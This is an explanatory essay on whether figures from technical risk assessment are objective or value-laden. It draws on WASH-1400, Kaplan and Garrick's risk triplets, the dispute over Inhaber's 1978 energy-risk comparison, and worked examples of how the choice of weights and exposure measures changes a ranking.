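# Is "risk" in technical risk assessment an objective quantity or a value-laden one?

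## How risk assessment turns a danger into a number

Technical risk assessment estimates, usually in figures, how much harm an activity, a substance or a machine may do. It developed into a separate discipline from the late 1960s, when public worry about new technologies created a demand for exact knowledge of their dangers. It usually produces a single figure, such as an expected number of deaths per year or one person's chance of dying in a certain kind of accident. Such figures are attractive because they let an official compare the dangers of a reactor, a motorway and a pesticide.

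Practitioners often call the figures from a risk assessment "objective risk" and contrast them with the "subjective" or "perceived" risk that members of the public report. Critics answer that the figures already contain judgments about what matters. Deciding who is right requires knowing how an assessor turns a danger into a number, and first what the word "risk" means.

### Five meanings of one word

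In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five common technical uses. Smoking illustrates most of them.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
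4. The expected value of such an event, meaning its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. Analysts who rank smoking above other hazards by its expected number of victims use the word this way.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel decides "under risk", whereas an explorer entering an unmapped jungle, with no idea how likely a tiger attack is, decides "under uncertainty".

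The contrast between the roulette wheel and the jungle comes from Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), which uses it to argue that new technologies usually resemble the jungle. Attempts to keep one of the five meanings and abolish the others mostly favour the fourth. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) dismissed such attempts as "linguistic imperialism". The fourth is still the standard meaning in professional risk analysis, and the dispute over objectivity is mainly about it.

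### The expected-value formula

An assessor who calculates expected-value risk takes each unwanted event that might happen, multiplies its probability by a number for its severity, and adds up the results:

risk = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + (pₙ × cₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first event and c₁ is its severity, and so on for the other events. The severity measure is the unit in which the assessor counts c. Deaths are a common choice. Engineers often use money instead, according to the TU Delft textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*, and the risk is then in euros per year.

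In Hansson's example, an operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. The risk is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths per operation, which means that a hundred such operations would kill seven people on average.

Because expected values add, an analyst can assess a complicated plant one accident at a time and sum the results. A very deadly accident can add little to the total if it is improbable enough. Hansson quotes a 1985 calculation about the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally consider, which kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Whether such an accident should count for so little depends on how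 possible losses should be added up.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Mathematicians have computed expected values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. Hansson traces this usage to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed the study.

Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a severe accident by counting past ones, because none of the about fifty commercial reactors running in the United States had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Earlier analysts had largely avoided calculating the probability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that a severe accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in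 property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the likelihood, which they put at around one in a million per reactor-year, and the agency conceded that nobody would ever know the exact value.

The 1975 team calculated the risk of a reactor accident with two techniques from the Defense Department and NASA. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and traces it back to pumps, valves and human errors, for which failure rates exist. By combining these rates, the team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for a hundred reactors. It then ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer to estimate the harm to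 people.

To compare the results with everyday dangers, the team defined risk as frequency (events per unit of time) multiplied by magnitude (consequences per event). It used car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal, which gives 50,000 deaths a year. In a population of 200 million, each person's chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 4,000 per year. The corresponding figure for reactor accidents was one in five billion.

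The definition remained in use even though the study lost its standing. After a review group reported on the study in September 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and accepted the group's warning about the absolute values of the risks. But the technique, known as probabilistic risk assessment, now plays "a major role" in the Commission's regulation, and the Commission counts WASH-1400 as the technique's first full-scope use. Some risk analysts regard expected value as the only correct sense of "risk", but Hansson cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on ordinary usage.

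### A list instead of a product

Two American consultants on reactor safety thought the single figure threw too much away. A risk analysis, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet consisting of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

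R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They therefore preferred to speak of "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence". Multiplying the two makes a rare catastrophe equal to a frequent minor accident, and they considered these "clearly not the same thing at all".

The list for the operation with 0.07 expected deaths has two rows, a 1% chance of five deaths and a 2% chance of one. If the two accidents cannot both happen, adding the probabilities from the worst row upwards gives a 1% chance of at least five deaths and a 3% chance of at least one. A different operation with a 7% chance of killing exactly one person has the same expected value, so 0.07 alone does not distinguish the two. Kaplan and Garrick call a graph of the cumulative probabilities a risk curve. Rasmussen's team had already published such curves, putting the probability of ten or more deaths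 at about one in three million per plant per year, and of a thousand or more at one in 100 million.

Because an analyst is seldom sure of the curve, Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition replaces it with a family of curves, each marked with a level of confidence. The analyst can then state with 90% confidence that the frequency of damage of a certain size will not exceed a certain value. Kaplan and Garrick also added a row for scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

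This approach keeps information that the product loses, but someone still has to decide what counts as damage. Kaplan and Garrick allow several kinds side by side, such as lives and property. When the curves of two designs cross, neither design is simply the riskier one. To rank them, the decision-maker must either put a value on each level of damage and average, or look at both curves and judge whether the safer-looking design is worth its extra cost. Both conceptions of risk remain in use. The Delft textbook covers expected value alongside the triplets, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, allows "risk" to mean either the probability that a system fails in a given period or the probabilities and consequences of its failure scenarios.

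The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", in ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a guideline that many companies and public bodies use. The effect may be good or bad, and its likelihood may be determined by objective or subjective methods. In ordinary speech, a risk is always of something unwelcome. Hansson observes that a tourist speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of it. Under the ISO definition, both face a risk. The definition also makes explicit that a risk exists only relative to somebody's objectives, and the weather does not determine whether those are the tourist's or the farmer's.

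### Three stages, two of them supposedly neutral

Assessors divide their work into stages. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) names three: identifying a hazard, estimating the level and extent of the harm, and evaluating whether the danger is acceptable. ISO uses the same sequence but calls the middle stage "analysis". For a reactor, assessors first identify the chains of failures that could melt the core. They then estimate the risk, which produces the one-in-20,000 figure and the casualty figures. Finally, they evaluate whether the country should accept that risk. Risk management comes afterwards, when policymakers choose between, say, regulating the hazard, taxing it and banning it. Whether officials can keep that decision separate from the estimate is disputed.

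On the standard account, identification and estimation are scientific and value-free, and values enter only with evaluation. Rasmussen's team followed this account when it published its estimates but left the judgment of whether nuclear risks were acceptable to "a broader segment of society". Shrader-Frechette attributes the account to the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple. She says they went further and held that evaluation can also be objective, provided assessors apply the same rule to every hazard, such as ignoring all risks below a certain probability. She calls this position, which she opposes, "naive positivism".

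The account is less naive than the label suggests. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, sets out the two assumptions it needs. The probability must be a real frequency or physical tendency, not somebody's degree of belief, and the severity must track an objective quantity, such as a number of deaths. If both hold, the product of probability and severity looks as factual as the load on a bridge. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010) challenges the account by comparing a risk assessment with an exemplary piece of science, and concludes that values from outside science influence both.

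### What "objective" and "value-laden" mean

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "objective" has three meanings here and writers slide between them.

"Objective" can mean independent of anyone's mind, and everyday talk tends to treat risk as objective in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. That person is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, since grass snakes have no poison. Kaplan and Garrick argued for the opposite view, using a case in which some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said that it did. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk "is relative to the observer" and that what people call absolute risk always turns out to be somebody else's perceived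 risk.

"Objective" can also mean free of value judgments. In *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, Hermansson (2012) finds that people who argue about objective risk often take this meaning for granted. She thinks the ideal of objectivity is worth keeping even though every description of a risk involves values.

"Objective" can also mean open to shared checking and criticism. Kaplan and Garrick deny that risk is independent of the observer, but they still call it "objective" because two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same curves. This is an idealisation, since real assessors never have identical evidence. Shrader-Frechette proposes a more practical standard, under which a risk judgment is objective if it survives tests of its predictions and criticism from scientists and from the laypeople the hazard affects. A judgment can meet this standard and still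 contain values.

A risk estimate can be subjective without being value-laden, or the reverse. A geologist's degree of belief that a fault will slip this century is subjective, but it need not express any view about what is good or bad. A count of deaths per mile travelled records events that happened whatever anyone thought of them, although someone's values may have shaped the choice to count deaths. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, treats subjective versus objective and value-laden versus factual as separate distinctions, and holds that risk has components on both sides of each.

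A claim is value-laden when it depends on a judgment about what matters, or how much it matters, that facts alone do not settle. Every risk is value-laden in a weak sense, because a risk is the possibility of something unwanted. This matters little when everyone agrees that the event is bad, as everyone in the reactor debate agreed about meltdowns.

Values affect a risk assessment more when they determine what the assessor measures. Rasmussen's team compared reactors with fires, dam failures and air crashes in graphs that count only deaths soon after an accident, because it lacked data on the long-term effects of the other disasters. It reported cancers separately, and estimated that a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million annual probability would cause about 170 cancers a year for a time. Anyone who thinks a death from cancer twenty years later should count as much as a death within weeks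 will want a different graph, and further measurement of reactors cannot show which graph the public should see.

Even when everyone agrees on which quantity to measure, values can also influence how an assessor measures it. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but not if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. He has the same evidence as before, but he now wants more because a mistake could kill him. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk, and they use the wider term epistemic risk for similar hazards in choosing a method or interpreting data.

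A defender of objective risk can reasonably reply to the complaint about the graphs that choosing deaths over cancers resembles choosing metres over feet, and that the facts determine the figure once the choice is stated. This reply works less well for the revolver, where the quantity is already settled but a judgment about consequences still affects what the assessor is prepared to assert. To produce a risk figure, someone selects the harms and a unit for them, decides whose exposure to measure, adds up the possible losses, and settles how much evidence a probability needs. It is more useful to ask at which of these steps the number depends on a choice that facts do not settle than to ask whether risk as a whole is objective.

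## Which harms count and how they are put on one scale

Before an assessor can multiply a probability by a severity, someone has to give the severity a number. They must choose which kinds of harm to include, what unit to measure each one in, and what weights to use to combine the different units into a single figure. People who agree that all the harms are bad can still disagree about each of these choices.

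Since early in the twentieth century, waterworks have added chlorine to drinking water to kill the organisms that cause typhoid. The chlorine also reacts to form chloroform and other chemicals that can cause cancer. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* reports that experts agree these cancers will kill fewer people than typhoid once did, and asks whether this is enough information for a decision. Typhoid is an acute disease that doctors can usually treat, while cancer is chronic and often untreatable. Someone who compares only deaths has decided that these differences do not matter.

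### Three choices behind one number

A technology can kill people suddenly in an explosion or slowly by poisoning, make them ill, or damage plants and animals. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, points out that an assessor who measures only one kind of harm favours technologies that do a little harm of many kinds over those that do a lot of one kind. He adds that the list of harms is often set arbitrarily, by professional custom or the limits of an agency's jurisdiction.

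Whether worry should count as a harm is disputed. People who live near a hazardous plant may lose sleep, quarrel and spend their time campaigning even if the plant never has an accident, and the stress can damage their health. Fischhoff thinks these effects may exceed the physical ones. But if assessors count the worry people actually feel, they penalise a technology for unfounded fears and reward one that has escaped public notice. Counting only the worry that well-informed people would feel avoids this, but leaves out distress that really occurs.

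Assessors then need a unit. For human health they have used deaths per year, loss of life expectancy and lost working days, among others. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes even the choice of a measure for deaths as "surprisingly complex and judgmental". Other harms have no accepted unit. Mother Earth News doubted that anyone could ever measure the overall damage acid rain does to lakes and forests, let alone compare it with deaths and cancers from a reactor meltdown.

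The weights matter most when two options do different kinds of harm. Suppose that, for the same output, system A causes 1 death and 1,000 lost working days, while system B causes 0.2 deaths and 6,500 lost days. To compare them, an assessor has to decide how many lost days count as much as one death.

| | Deaths | Lost days | Total at 6,000 days per death | Total at 7,000 days per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
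| System A | 1 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| System B | 0.2 | 6,500 | 7,700 | 7,900 |

A has the lower risk if a death counts as 6,000 days, and B does if it counts as 7,000. If a death counts as w days, the totals are equal when w + 1,000 = 0.2w + 6,500, so w = 6,875. More accurate accident records would not help decide whether a death should count as more or less than that, because the figures in both columns are already exact.

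The 6,000-day weight for a death can be supported by a factual calculation, but only for someone who has already decided that what matters about a death is the work the person would have done. At 250 working days a year, 6,000 days is 24 years of work, which could be roughly what an employer loses when a worker dies in mid-career.

### Defining risk as a political act

In 1984 Fischhoff and two colleagues argued that defining risk is a political act. They reasoned that officials cannot manage a risk well without an explicit definition that people accept. Any definition gives some bad consequences more weight than others, so it expresses the values of whoever wrote it. Those values, and therefore the definition, can change with the decision-maker, the technologies and the decision at hand.

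Their method keeps the numbers but makes the value choices explicit. The analyst lists the kinds of consequence, scores each technology on each kind, gives each kind a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. When they applied this method to six competing energy technologies, which ones came out as riskier depended on how they defined risk.

Fischhoff later wrote that the choice of a definition of risk can affect who wins a policy debate, which safety measures get money and who holds political power. Often nobody notices that a choice has been made, because analysts follow the custom of the discipline that first studied the hazard.

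*Value Structures Underlying Risk Assessments* (Humphreys, 1982) describes studies of groups whose members had conflicting interests and had to choose between projects. The researchers wanted the members to state how much of one advantage they would trade for another. The skilled negotiators did not want to. They argued instead for a heavier weight on whichever dimension their own project scored well on, and then used the group's new policy to justify choosing that project.

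However, the choice of weights does not always affect how technologies rank. If one technology does less harm than another of every kind on the list, its total is lower under any set of positive weights. Politics can then affect the ranking only through the list or the measurements. It is therefore worth checking, in any real controversy, whether the weights made a difference.

### Inhaber's comparison of energy sources

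The best-known attempt to put different technologies on one scale of harm is *Risk of Energy Production*, a 1978 report by the physicist Herbert Inhaber. He was a scientific adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, which published the report. The report ranked eleven ways of producing energy by the working days lost to death, injury and disease per megawatt-year, the energy a one-megawatt plant delivers by running for a year.

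In *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?*, Inhaber added up the harm at every stage of energy production, from the mine to the working plant. He says a solar panel on a roof looks harmless because people see only the last stage. Sunlight and wind are weak sources of energy, so collecting a useful amount takes a great deal of steel, glass and copper, and some of the people who mine and process the raw materials are hurt or killed.

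Each step of the calculation was simple. Suppose mining 1,000 tons of ore takes 500 days of labour, and miners lose an average of 0.01 days to accidents and disease for each day they work. The miners then lose 5 days per 1,000 tons. Multiplying that rate by the tons of ore a solar plant needs per megawatt-year gives one entry in the plant's total. Inhaber made similar calculations for construction and maintenance, used other methods for transport and air pollution, and counted each death as 6,000 lost days. He called that number arbitrary, though he noted in a later paper, *Relative Energy Risk*, that the American National Standards Institute and occupational health bodies often used it.

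For nuclear power, Inhaber took the highest estimate of each component of risk that he could find in a group of published studies, to avoid suspicion of bias. The group included work by John Holdren, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a well-known critic of nuclear power. Inhaber gives these results for eight of the eleven systems, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

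| Energy source | Days lost by workers | Days lost by the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 73 | 2,010 | 2,083 |
| Oil | 18 | 1,920 | 1,938 |
| Methanol from wood | 1,270 | 0.4 | 1,270 |
| Wind | 282 | 539 | 821 |
| Solar photovoltaic | 188 | 511 | 699 |
| Solar thermal electric | 101 | 510 | 611 |
| Solar space heating | 103 | 9.5 | 113 |
| Nuclear | 8.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

Only natural gas did better than nuclear power. Solar heating came out about eleven times as dangerous as nuclear power, and wind about eighty times. Coal and oil did worst because of air pollution, and workers lost the most days with methanol because logging is dangerous. Inhaber wrote that neither he nor the Board was recommending any energy system. The nuclear industry's trade journals nevertheless welcomed the report, and summaries appeared in *New Scientist* and *Science*.

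### Errors, models and values in the dispute

Holdren and several colleagues checked the report and found mistakes throughout. He called it "by far the most incompetent technical document" he had known grown-ups to distribute. *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 1979), a magazine column by two of his allies, brought his criticisms to a wide audience. It attacked the "nuclear establishment" as well as the report. The column is openly partisan, but other critics independently confirmed several of its points. Only some of the objections concern values.

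Many of the criticisms were about plain facts. According to Ehrlich and Ehrlich, Inhaber misread a table, which made his figure for the materials in a wind plant 50 times too high. They say he then confused the plant's annual output with its lifetime output, which multiplied the error by 20 and implied that a four-megawatt wind generator needed 380,000 tons of steel. Later he made the reverse mistake, which brought the net error back to a factor of 50. Rogers and Templin (1980), two scientists at the National Research Council of Canada, which coordinated the country's solar and wind research, put the error even higher. Their *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources* compared Inhaber's figure of about 760 tonnes per megawatt-year with 9.9 tonnes for a large American machine then under construction and 6.9 tonnes in a Canadian design study.

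Labour and transport raised similar problems. Inhaber assumed that mostly "roofing and sheet metal" workers, one of the most dangerous occupational categories, would build and maintain renewable plants. He also assumed that trains would carry rock for dams and heat storage as far as they carry coal, several hundred miles on average, which multiplied one group of risks by almost 25. He later said he had used the coal distance for materials other than sand as "a crude approximation" because he lacked better data. An assessor can find out how far rock travels and who installs solar panels without judging how bad an injury is.

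Inhaber also made a mistake about air pollution from coal. A letter to *Science* from Berkeley, *Letters/energy: calculating the risks. 2* (1979), showed that his upper figure for deaths from sulphur dioxide corresponded to emissions five times higher than those he said he was considering. The error inflated the public harm from coal by a factor of 1.3.

The fiercest argument was over how Inhaber treated back-up power. Wind and solar plants cannot always generate, so he assumed that coal plants would supply the electricity about a quarter of the time, and he counted the harm from that coal against the wind or solar plant. This added roughly 520 days, a quarter of coal's 2,083, and made up most of the totals for wind and for both kinds of solar electricity. Rogers and Templin put back-up's share of the total at 64% for wind, 75% for photovoltaic power and 86% for solar thermal power. They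 thought that an analyst might make a case for including back-up, though a weak one, but that it was inexcusable to leave it unmentioned, as Inhaber had done in a journal article and a press release.

Holdren objected that any plant meant to run continuously needs back-up when it is out of service, and that Inhaber ignored this for coal and nuclear plants. He also expected the first wind and solar plants to work as "fuel savers" on an existing grid, with coal plants burning less whenever the wind blew. On this view, wind power should get credit for the coal it saved, whereas Inhaber had counted the coal burned on calm days against it. Inhaber argued that consumers still need electricity on calm days. In his later paper, he replaced coal with the average national mix of power plants and showed the results with and without back-up.

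The two sides were partly answering different questions. Holdren asked what happens to total harm when a country adds a wind turbine to its grid, and Inhaber asked how much harm would result from supplying reliable power mainly from wind. Each question has a factual answer. The question a government should ask depends on what it is considering building. An assessor who reports a single total for "wind" has picked one question without saying so.

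Back-up alone did not produce Inhaber's result. Subtracting Rogers and Templin's back-up shares from his totals leaves about 86 days for solar thermal power, 175 for photovoltaic power and 296 for wind, all well above the 10 for nuclear. The remainder came from construction, materials and maintenance. In another letter to *Science*, *Letters/energy: calculating the risk* (1979), the firm Lemberg Consultants removed the risks of building the plants as well as those of back-up, and found that the nonconventional systems were then less risky than the conventional ones. This correction is drastic, because people do get hurt during construction, but Ehrlich and Ehrlich say that Inhaber counted construction risks for solar plants and not for conventional ones.

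The amount of material in turn depended on the design. For solar heating, Inhaber used a house in Toronto with 100 square metres of collectors and a 91-cubic-metre steel water tank. Rogers and Templin said that 36 square metres and a 3.2-cubic-metre tank would deliver the same heat with 5.5 times less steel. With that design, a sunnier city and better equipment, solar heating would cause 6.2 lost days, fewer than nuclear power. Their corrections to the wind system reduced its total from 822 days to 11. They did not believe either of their own figures, because both relied on the rest of Inhaber's data. They concluded only that his method was too uncertain to support a ranking.

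No measurement could settle the remaining choices. Inhaber set a death equal to 6,000 lost days and counted a day lost to a sprained ankle the same as a day lost to cancer. He also added workers' losses to the public's, a step he later called "purely optional", since others might prefer to weight the two differently or keep them apart. Workers are paid for the dangers they face and have some choice about them, which might justify giving their losses less weight, but someone who doubts that a logger has much choice might refuse to do so.

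Changing this weight reorders parts of the table. If a worker's lost day counts half as much as a member of the public's, methanol falls to 635, below wind at 680. If it counts double, methanol rises to about 2,540 and becomes the worst source, ahead of coal. But nuclear power has lower figures than wind and all three kinds of solar power for both workers and the public, so it stays below them however the two groups are weighted. The effect of the 6,000 days is harder to judge, because the published totals combine deaths with lesser injuries, so a reader cannot recalculate them at 3,000 or 12,000 days.

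The corrections that could overturn Inhaber's main result concerned tonnes of steel, maintenance crews, system design and back-up. A person could accept all of them and still agree with him about what a death is worth, so his study is a weaker example of values disguised as science than critics sometimes suggest. Reporting a single total did make the mistakes harder to see. *Risky business* (1979), a critique by analysts at an energy consultancy, judged the aim of the study worth pursuing but complained that his way of reporting the calculations obscured important information and that he had not listed the data behind them.

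### Whether one scale is possible

Weaver (1979), an editorial writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, partly defended Inhaber in *Inhaber and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a speech to a conference on regulation. She granted that he had probably made mistakes but thought that these did not explain his critics' fury. She argued that they were offended by the assumption that the dangers of different energy sources vary in degree and not in kind. In her view, once analysts put nuclear and solar power on the same scale, the choice between them becomes a matter of more or less danger, and nobody can call a person an enemy of the people just for choosing one over the other.

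Weaver also saw that the assumption might be false, because some disasters may be so horrible that it is reasonable to refuse any chance of them, and some harms, such as causing a child to be born with deformities, may be worse than death. An assessor can give a harm worse than death a weight of more than 6,000 days. But no finite weight can express the view that a disaster is unacceptable at any probability, because multiplying it by a small enough probability makes the result negligible. Someone who holds that view rejects the expected-value formula, at least for that disaster.

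The National Academies describe an alternative to a single scale, which is to estimate each harmful effect separately. This suits people who think that certain victims deserve special protection or that certain illnesses are especially worth avoiding. But whoever makes the decision must then weigh the harms. If nothing else distinguishes systems A and B, an official who sees only the separate figures and picks B to save lives has treated a death as worth at least 6,875 lost days, perhaps without ever having thought of that number.

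### Lives or years of life

Even an assessor who looks only at deaths has to decide whether they are all equally bad. Inhaber admitted that the proper value of a death would vary greatly, from a 90-year-old whom air pollution kills a week early to a 20-year-old who dies in a coal mine. He still assigned 6,000 days to each death, which is more than 800 times the week of life that the 90-year-old lost.

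The alternative to counting deaths is to count the years of life lost to a hazard. Suppose that polluted air kills ten elderly people who would each have lived another five years, and a mine accident kills two young workers who would each have lived another sixty. The pollution is five times worse by number of deaths, but the accident is worse by years of life, with 120 lost against 50. The remaining years come from actuarial tables, and the two calculations can be equally accurate.

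One reason to count years of life lost instead of deaths is that a safety measure can only postpone a death, and it seems to matter whether it does so for a week or for sixty years. But counting years makes an old person's death a smaller loss than a young person's, and many people think that everyone has an equal claim not to be killed by someone else's power station, whatever their age. It also makes a seriously ill person's death a smaller loss than that of a healthy person of the same age, which troubles even some people who accept the point about age. Fischhoff observes that using lost life expectancy places particular worth on the lives of the young, and that counting deaths also expresses a value, since it treats immediate and long-delayed deaths alike.

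The choice could change a comparison like Inhaber's. If air pollution mostly kills people who are old or ill, and industrial accidents mostly kill people of working age, counting years of life lost would lower coal's total relative to that of technologies whose harm comes from mining and construction.

### Counting only deaths

An analyst might hope to avoid these problems by counting only deaths. Deaths are recorded, while the count of "lost days" depends on sick-pay rules and on how readily doctors sign certificates. Nobody disputes that a death is bad. On this view, an analyst who reports only the number of deaths has kept personal values out of the figure as far as possible.

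The claim about records is true of some deaths, such as those of miners killed in a roof collapse, which inspectors can count. But most of the harm in the coal row of Inhaber's table comes from air pollution, and death certificates don't attribute those deaths to power stations. Researchers have to calculate them from emissions, exposure and an assumed relation between dose and disease, which is how the upper figure for sulphur dioxide could match the wrong emissions without a death count revealing the error. Cancers that appear decades after a release of radiation also have to be calculated. An assessor has to rely on estimates to include these victims, because accepting only recorded deaths would leave them out.

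Agreeing that death is bad does not help much either, because people disagree about everything else. A measure that leaves out injuries gives them a weight of zero. If only deaths count, system A is five times as dangerous as system B, and would be even if B caused a million lost days. Few people who prefer to count deaths believe that a difference of 0.8 deaths outweighs any amount of injury.

The defence is stronger if it is limited to cases where injuries and illnesses rise and fall in step with deaths. The number of deaths can then stand in for all of them, and the ranking will be the same whatever the weights. An assessor can check, as a factual matter, whether this pattern holds. It may well hold for two similar coal mines. It does not hold for Systems A and B, since one has 1,000 lost days per death and the other has 32,500, and it may not hold for technologies as different as logging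 and uranium mining.

Humphreys suggests a less innocent reason why some experts promote an index of deaths as the only measure that matters. They may want to advance a technology that has a good record on deaths but does worse on other things people care about, such as long-lived waste or centralised control. The death figures can still be accurate, but another study confirming that few people have died will not change the minds of opponents who object to the waste.

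## Whose exposure is measured and against what

Even an assessor who counts only deaths has to divide the count by some measure of exposure, such as years, workers, miles or tons of product. Fifty deaths a year would be few for a country's roads but many for one factory. Two analysts with identical death records can choose different exposure measures and disagree about whether an industry is getting safer.

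### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

The usual example is American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell steeply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand employees, as shown in graphs by the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson that appear in the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*.

Both trends can be true because deaths per ton equal deaths per worker multiplied by workers per ton. If machines let fewer people dig the same coal, deaths per ton fall even when each job is as dangerous as before. Suppose a mine modernises, and these are its long-run annual averages:

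| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 1,000 | 400 |
| Coal | 1 million tons | 2 million tons |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per million tons | 2 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 2 | 2.5 |

A miner at this mine is 25% more likely to die on the job than before but produces five times as much coal, so deaths per ton have fallen by three quarters. The union can truthfully report the higher risk per miner, and the owner the lower number of deaths per ton.

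Even the union's figure depends on what counts as exposure. If miners used to work 2,000 hours a year and now work 2,500, the mine's death rate is one per million hours in both periods. A year in the job has become more dangerous only because miners work more hours.

Crouch and Wilson matched each measure to a point of view. Deaths per ton suit a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, while deaths per thousand employees may matter more to a labour leader.

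### Nine ways to state a risk of death

In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1997) lists nine ways to express a risk of death. One is loss of life expectancy, and the other eight each divide deaths by a different quantity. A hypothetical chemical plant shows how much the results can differ. Each year it makes 50,000 tons of a chemical, worth $100 million, and releases 10 tons of it into the air. The gas kills two people a year, both among the 20,000 who live within three miles of the plant, in a city of 2 million.

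| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deaths per million people in the city | 1 |
| Deaths per million people within three miles | 100 |
| Deaths per facility | 2 |
| Deaths per ton released | 0.2 |
| Deaths per thousand tons produced | 0.04 |
| Deaths per million dollars of product | 0.02 |

Slovic's other two measures are deaths per unit of concentration and deaths per ton that people absorb.

The measures also change for different reasons. If the firm doubles production without releasing more gas, deaths per ton produced fall by half, although the same number of neighbours die. If the city annexes its suburbs, deaths per million residents fall even though nothing has changed at the plant.

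### Miles, trips and hours

A similar choice arises with travel. The death rates in this comparison are invented, but they reflect the fact that much of the danger of flying comes at take-off and landing, and so grows little with distance.

| | Car | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trip | 10 miles, half an hour | 1,000 miles, two hours |
| Passenger deaths per billion trips | 50 | 100 |
| Passenger deaths per billion hours | 100 | 50 |
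| Passenger deaths per billion miles | 5 | 0.1 |

The plane is fifty times safer than the car per mile and twice as safe per hour, but twice as dangerous per trip. Someone who has to reach a city 1,000 miles away should compare the risk per mile, since the alternative is to drive those 1,000 miles. Someone choosing between a weekend at a nearby lake and a weekend abroad should compare the risk per trip. The risk per hour is more useful for comparing travel with other ways to spend an afternoon.

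Per-mile rates can also hide an improvement. If a town lets shops open closer to people's homes, residents drive less and fewer of them die in crashes, but deaths per mile may not change.

### Averages and the people who bear the risk

An average over a population can hide who is in danger. Suppose a city of a million people faces two hazards. One gives every resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. The other gives a hundred residents a one-in-a-hundred chance and threatens nobody else. Each hazard kills one person a year on average, so the average risk per resident is the same. But each of those hundred residents faces a risk from the second hazard 10,000 times greater than anyone faces from the first.

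A regulator can protect the most exposed people by limiting their individual risk, which is one person's chance of death per year. But a firm can meet this limit by spreading the same danger over more people. If two hundred half-time workers replace a hundred full-time workers in a hazardous job, the highest individual risk falls by half and the expected number of deaths stays the same.

The people most exposed to a hazard may not be the most susceptible to it. According to the National Academies, supporters of adding fluoride to public water called it a safe and cost-effective way to improve dental health, while opponents pointed to possible bone fractures in the elderly and fluorosis in people with poor kidney function. Medical research can establish whether those harms occur and how often, but not how rare a vulnerability has to be before a town may disregard it.

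Some errors about exposure are purely factual. Analysts are sometimes told to assume that growers apply pesticides according to the rules and that farm workers wear protective gear. According to the National Academies, large numbers of migrant workers do not regularly protect themselves, so the resulting estimates are seriously low. Anyone can correct the error by observing what happens in the fields.

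Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, many of them poor and African American, already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites when a company proposed a plant to decontaminate soil. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate the marginal risk, meaning how much the plant's emissions would add to residents' health risks. Community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of toxic exposure.

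The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole. That meant studying how the hazards interacted, whether existing exposures had left residents more vulnerable, and how Chester compared with richer towns nearby. Even if the state's figure was accurate, it left all of this out.

### Consent and bystanders

Dividing deaths by the number of people exposed does not account for whether those people agreed to the exposure. The National Academies give the example of a motorcyclist who crashes into a pedestrian. If both die, an assessor who only counts deaths gives them equal weight, although only the motorcyclist chose to ride and benefited from it. Equal weight may be right, but choosing it is still a judgment about how much consent matters.

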